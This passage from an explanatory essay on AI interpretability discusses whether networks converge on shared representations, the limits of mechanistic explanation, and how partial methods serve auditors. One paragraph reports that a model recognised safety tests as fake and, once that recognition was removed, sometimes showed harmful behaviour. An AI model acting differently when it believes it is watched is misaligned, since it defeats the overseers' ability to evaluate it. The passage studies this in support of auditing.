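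Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once and can be misleading. If a layer has far more neurons than there are items, even random activations put every pair of items at nearly the same distance, so two random networks can look almost identical. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, so the best match between layers tends to be higher by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which item in one network was matched to which in the other and recording how high the score got by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still placed many of the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

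*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examined this difference by gradually tightening the definition of agreement. With a loose definition, larger vision models generally matched more strongly. But when two networks also had to agree to within 0.01 on how similar a pair of items was, only about 5% of the agreement remained. So two networks may both place "dog" near "wolf" but differ on how near.

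Rough labels for concepts may therefore carry over between networks better than exact measurements do. Networks with similar representations can also use different mechanisms, as the clock and pizza networks both put numbers on circles but combined them differently. The best evidence that mechanisms carry over comes from specific results on different networks. For example, the trick with long nested lists also worked on dense networks, and Nanda's results on Qwen resemble those on Claude.

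### What kind of understanding to aim for

Networks may look messy partly because they are described at the wrong level. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point about neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the chip from an early home computer, ran three video games on it, and studied it with standard methods from brain research. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped one game but not the others. Those transistors did simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were for that game. The analysis did not reveal that the chip can be explained briefly in terms of registers and instructions.

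The modular-addition network had the same problem. Its weights looked random until researchers described them as waves. A better choice of concepts might also make language models easier to understand. The chip is a weaker comparison in one respect, because engineers designed it in levels so that people could work with it, and nobody designed a language model's mechanisms that way. Researchers have found duplicated and tangled structure in trained networks, which suggests that some of the complexity is in the networks themselves and would remain even with better concepts.

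Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop expecting a complete mechanistic explanation. Their main argument is that a large model is a complex system, and nobody should expect to compress it into an account that fits in a person's head. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with large-scale patterns in a network's activations and work down only where necessary, much as scientists study the weather without following individual molecules. They add that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced few practical results.

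Attribution graphs help with about a quarter of prompts and explain only part of each answer, which supports much of this argument. But the argument is stronger against explaining a whole network than against explaining particular behaviour in it. The account of nested lists covers a tiny part of a small network, yet it predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for.

Nanda's position has moved in this direction. In 2025 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind said they were giving less priority to fully reverse-engineering networks and more to practical problems where they could measure progress. Consistent with this, he thinks the Jacobian lens will be moderately useful to people auditing a model, mainly by suggesting possibilities they had not considered, and he would not be surprised if it failed in any particular investigation.

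Partial understanding can already be useful. During safety tests, the lens sometimes picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. An auditor can use this result without knowing how the rest of the model works. But partial methods are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If the lens shows nothing suspicious, there may still be a problem in the large part of the model that it does not cover.

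Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will eventually give interpretability researchers better concepts. Researchers currently choose what to count as a feature, and sparse autoencoders build in the assumption that few features are active at once. If theorists could derive which structures gradient descent tends to produce, researchers would have a reason to look for those structures and a way to test whether they had found the right ones. The best example so far is the waves that networks use to do modular addition, but theorists derived them only after Nanda and colleagues had found them by reverse-engineering a network. Nobody has yet used a theory of training to predict an unknown mechanism in a large language model.
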